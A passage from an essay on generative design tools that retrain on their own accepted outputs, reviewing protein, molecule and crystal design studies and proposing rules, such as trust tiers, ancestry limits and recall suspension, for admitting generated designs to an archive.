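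A smaller comparison in *ProHiFlo* hints at the same bias. Wang and colleagues trained one version of their protein generator on 73,582 experimental structures and 127,418 predicted ones, and another on the experimental structures alone. They measured designability, the share of generated shapes for which one program can find a sequence that a second program predicts will fold into that shape. Without the predicted structures, designability fell by 2.3 percentage points, while novelty and diversity scores rose by 2.4 and 2.2 points.

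This is weak evidence because the differences are close to the size of the error bars and the second version had much less data. The paper's text defines novelty and diversity so that lower scores are better, but its tables mark higher scores as better, so it isn't certain that either improved.

Other results support training on predicted structures. In *Proteína*, Geffner, Didi and colleagues (2025) started with about 214 million predicted structures and trained protein generators on the 21 million that passed tests of confidence, length and compactness. That is about 35 times as much data as earlier generators of this type used, and the resulting models produced designable proteins of up to 800 amino acids, longer than any before. The experimental collections that earlier generators trained on typically held about 20,000 structures, so excluding all predictions would have left far less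 training data. The researchers also fine-tuned some models on natural proteins afterwards, and introduced measures that compare whole sets of generated proteins with reference sets.

How well an example's sequence and structure match can matter more than whether a computer produced them. Reidenbach, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Synthetic Sequences Unlock Structural Diversity*, examined a widely used set of AlphaFold predictions, which pair natural sequences with predicted structures. When they refolded the sequences with ESMFold, another prediction program, only 19.1% came within 2 ångströms of the stored structure. They therefore used ProteinMPNN to write four new sequences for each structure, folded them with ESMFold, and kept the sequence whose predicted structure was closest to the original.

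Training on the new pairs improved a generator called La-Proteína. In a test of 500 proteins, the number of distinct structures among its successful designs rose 32.9%, from 213 to 283. The share of designs whose own sequence folded into the intended structure rose from 81.0% to 92.2%.

Simply discarding the structures that failed a test worked much worse. With a different generator, Reidenbach and colleagues kept only structures for which ProteinMPNN could write a sequence that folded back correctly. Distinct successful designs fell from 154 to 120, and the success rate from 76.8% to 72.2%. The filtered set was about a quarter of the original size, which may explain part of the decline. A strict test can evidently remove useful variety along with the errors.

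The improvement from the new pairs also calls for some caution, because ESMFold helped select the training data and is also used in the standard success measures for these generators. If ESMFold has a systematic error, a generator that learned the error would score better. This would be a small-scale version of the long-run result from Yi and colleagues, and only laboratory tests of the new proteins could rule it out.

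### A molecule loop and a crystal loop

Two other studies ran for several rounds and show what happens to the properties a test checks and to those it doesn't. In *Active Learning Enables Generation of Molecules that Advance the Known Pareto Front* (2025), Antoniuk, Li and colleagues looked for molecules with high density and a high heat of formation, which measures stored chemical energy. They started with 10,206 known molecules. In each of four rounds, a search proposed new molecules using models that predict the two properties. Quantum simulations then calculated the true values for some of these molecules, and the prediction models trained on the results.

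The simulations cut the typical prediction error on generated molecules held back for testing by 75% for density and 83% for heat of formation. The paper's headline figure is a reduction of up to 19-fold. Of the molecules the models rated excellent on both properties, only 7% really were at first, but 86% were after three rounds.

Stability was not part of the objective in the first three rounds. In simulation, 99.6% of the known molecules were stable, as expected for molecules that chemists had made. Of the generated molecules, 34% were stable in round 1, 15% in round 2 and 11% in round 3. When Antoniuk and colleagues ran the improved search for 500 molecules without a stability requirement, only 0.4% were stable. Stability behaved much like an unstated constraint, because almost every existing example met it and the search produced unstable molecules once they scored better on other properties.

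For round 4, the researchers trained a classifier on the stable and unstable molecules from earlier rounds and rejected any proposal it predicted to be unstable. This raised the stable share to about 22%. In testing, the classifier had ranked a stable molecule above an unstable one about 97% of the time. But the search tried a huge number of molecules against it, and roughly four in five of the top 500 that passed were unstable in simulation. A second model that judges ordinary designs well can still misjudge designs that a search optimized to pass it.

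Chemists often use a formula-based score to estimate how easy a molecule is to make, but this score did even worse. Of the generated molecules that passed its recommended cutoff, 14% were stable, compared with 13% of all the generated molecules.

The crystal loop relied more on learned models. In *InvDesFlow-AL*, Han, Guo and colleagues (2025) sought crystals with low formation energy, a sign of stability. Their generator proposed crystals, a learned model of atomic forces adjusted each structure, and another learned model predicted its formation energy. The generator then trained on the crystals with the lowest predicted energy. Over five rounds, the average predicted energy of its output fell from −1.14 to −2.03, −2.93, −3.56 and −3.77 electronvolts.

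This is a clear measurement of selection drift in the intended direction. The first two steps were about 0.9 each, and the last was 0.21. The drift could have slowed because the selected crystals had become more alike, or because the search was approaching a physical limit.

In a separate ten-round search for crystals that resist breaking down into other compounds, the mix of elements also ended up very different from that in the Materials Project, a large public database. The generator came to favor crystals with many elements, which the researchers welcome as new territory but admit are hard to make. The scoring rule for low formation energy gave no credit to crystals already in databases. Rewarding novelty in this way suits a search for new materials, but a tool that relies on precedent to protect people needs a rule that favors designs with precedent.

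The two studies differ in too many ways to show that simulation is a better test than learned models. But in the first three rounds of the molecule study, the researchers simulated a random selection of proposals, good and bad, and kept the failures as examples of what to avoid. Any archive could adopt this practice. An archive that stores only accepted designs has no examples of failure for training a later test.

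### Four possible rules for admission

An archive could test generated designs and set rules for how those that pass may be used. The four rules here are proposals that none of these studies tested in a design loop, although medical devices and protein databases provide some related experience.

Generated designs could go into a provisional tier that the tool may train on, while the closeness check uses only the trusted tier. In the railing example, this holds the average gap at 85 mm as long as the trusted tier contains only human designs. However, the trusted tier would still become outdated, so the archive needs another rule for promoting designs to it. The software would also have to keep provisional designs out of the check, because people can ignore a label, as many users of protein databases do.

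The archive could refuse to trust any design more than a set number of generated steps from a human original. With a limit of one step, trusted generated railings have gaps that average 85 mm, and about one in 740 is dangerous. With a limit of three, the average can reach 95 mm, and one in six is dangerous. A safe limit therefore depends on how far the search moves in each step, which is hard to know for a feature nobody measures.

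An ancestry limit would also block good designs that took many small refinements to reach. If a model trains on the whole archive, every new design descends from the latest generated ones, and the tool soon runs out of designs it may promote to trusted status. An engineer could restart the count by redrawing a design, but only for the dimensions the engineer chose. So far, only arithmetic supports the limit.

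A design could become trusted only after people have lived with it for several years. This is the closest match to what made the human corpus valuable, but it is slow and may miss problems while they are still small. Suppose 1,000 railings from each batch spend three years in homes with small children, and 1% of dangerous railings injure a child each year. The chance of at least one injury is about 4% for the batch with 85 mm gaps, 50% for 90 mm gaps and 99% for 95 mm gaps.

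The first batch would therefore probably enter the archive, and the second might well too. The delay still helps, because the third batch would go into use after six years instead of in the third month. But the test works by exposing children to the hazard, and it fails if parents don't report injuries or if nobody connects them with the railing. Even three years would have been too short to catch the flaws in some of the recalled surgical meshes. Developers should apply this rule only to designs that have already passed every easier test.

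**Suspending descendants after a recall.** If a trusted design turns out to be harmful, the archive could suspend every design derived from it until someone checks whether they share the fault. American medical device law is usually more lenient, and lets even a recalled device serve as a predicate, the earlier device with which a new one is compared for clearance. Suspending descendants requires complete parent records, and it can take a great deal of work when the descendants come from a model trained on the whole archive. If the fault is found after three years of monthly rounds, about 36 versions of the tool may have learned from the faulty design.

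Deleting the design from the archive doesn't remove its influence from those versions. The developer must either retrain from a copy stored before the design was admitted or test the later designs for the specific fault. Testing takes less work when the fault is easy to measure, such as a gap. If nobody can yet measure the fault, retraining from a stored copy is the only reliable remedy, so the developer should save one in the archive before each round of admissions.
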